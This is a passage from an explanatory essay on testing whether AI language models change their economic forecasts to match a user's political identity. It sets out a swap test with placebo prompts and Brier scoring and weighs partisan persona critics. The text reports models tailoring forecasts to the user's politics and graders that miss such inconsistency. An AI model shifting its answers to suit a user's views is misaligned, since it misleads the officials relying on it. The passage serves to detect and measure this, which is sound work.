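OpenAI's standard requires a model's reasoning and factual grounding to stay the same however slanted the prompt is, which would rule out a forecast that changes with the user's politics. But the grader scores each answer separately, so it could miss the difference between forecasts of 26 and 34 percent, which both look reasonable on their own. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure is little help in estimating how often responses about politics are biased.

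The closest thing to a forecasting test is part of Anthropic's preparation for the 2026 US midterm elections. Anthropic gave its models more than 600 prompts on subjects including polling and key races, but the aim was to see whether they searched the web for current information. Adding forecasts to the paired tests would be easy and wouldn't require a grader, because one probability can be subtracted from the other.

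### A swap test for an office

An office doesn't have to wait for the laboratories. It can test its own system by changing the identity and keeping everything else the same:

1. **Fix the evidence.** Put the same data and news reports in every prompt, turn off web search and memory, and record the model version. Start a new conversation for each run.
2. **Change the identity.** Ask for a forecast with no identity, with each party's persona, and with a user from each party. Include the professional persona that the office normally uses.
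3. **Add placebo lines.** In some prompts, replace the identity with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as "The user works on the third floor."
4. **Repeat.** Write several versions of each prompt, run each one several times and compare the averages.
5. **Score.** Save every forecast before the outcome is known, and calculate Brier scores afterwards.

The placebo shows how much the forecast moves when a prompt changes in a way that shouldn't matter. If the default forecast is 40 percent and two placebo lines give 38 and 41 percent, a political cue that gives 42 percent has had no clear effect. A cue that gives 24 percent has had one, because the forecast moved much further than it did with either placebo.

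Adding new wordings is more useful than running the same wording more times. Suppose forecasts have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs and 3 points between wordings, and the office can do 60 runs per identity. The difference between two identities' average forecasts has a standard deviation of 1.9 points with five wordings run twelve times each, and 1.0 points with twenty wordings run three times each.

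Detecting a shift takes an afternoon, but detecting a loss of accuracy can take far longer. When a persona forecasts q and the true chance is p, the loss in Brier score averages (q − p)², with a standard deviation of 2|q − p|√(p(1 − p)) across questions. The average loss therefore exceeds two standard errors only after about

n = 16p(1 − p) / (q − p)²

independent questions. With p at 30 percent and q at 26, n is 2,100. An office that forecasts recessions once a quarter would need more than 500 years. With p at 40 percent and q at 24, n is 150, which is feasible if the office combines many kinds of forecasts.

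The office should therefore decide in advance how large a shift it will accept, rather than wait for evidence of lost accuracy. A natural rule is to investigate any shift that is clearly larger than the placebo's and would change a decision. The office should also repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model or the system prompt.

### Opposing personas as critics

An office could also use identities openly, by having the model criticize each forecast both as a declared Democrat and as a declared Republican. The main argument for this is that personas can find evidence the model misses by default. For example, Stevanović's two economist personas compared 2021 with different periods, and an official who saw both comparisons would have understood the uncertainty better than one who saw a single number. Declaring the personas also removes the deception, because the official knows that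 each critic is arguing a case.

The experiments on persuasion point the other way. In Aldahoul and colleagues' study, models became persuasive when they were instructed to argue for a side, which is what critics do. An official who heard critics from both sides could still end up further to the right, because conservative advocacy multiplied the odds that people would support the conservative side by 2.16, while liberal advocacy multiplied the odds of supporting the liberal side by about 1.5. The two estimates are imprecise, though, and nobody in the study heard a conservative and a liberal advocate on the same proposal.

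Party labels would also encourage officials to discount arguments because of the label rather than the content. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants resisted sound economics when they thought it came from the other side. If officials can choose which critic to consult, many will probably choose the one they agree with. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people read advice from several AI advisors and then picked one for new tasks. They tended to pick advisors whose recommendations had matched their own values.

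An office can get most of the benefit of partisan critics without assigning parties. It can ask one copy of the model for the best evidence that the risk of recession is above 40 percent, and another for the best evidence that it is below. Neither copy has a political identity that could turn it into a caricature or make officials dismiss it. Partisan critics are more useful when the office wants to predict how each party will react to a policy rather than how the economy will perform.

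Critics of either kind should supply evidence, and a model without a persona should make the forecast. Staff would check the evidence and add equal amounts for each side to the prompt, because a single sentence of good or bad news moved some models' forecasts by more than 20 points in Cho and Koshiyama's tests. If the office also keeps the forecast made before the criticism, it can later score both to see whether the critics improved it.
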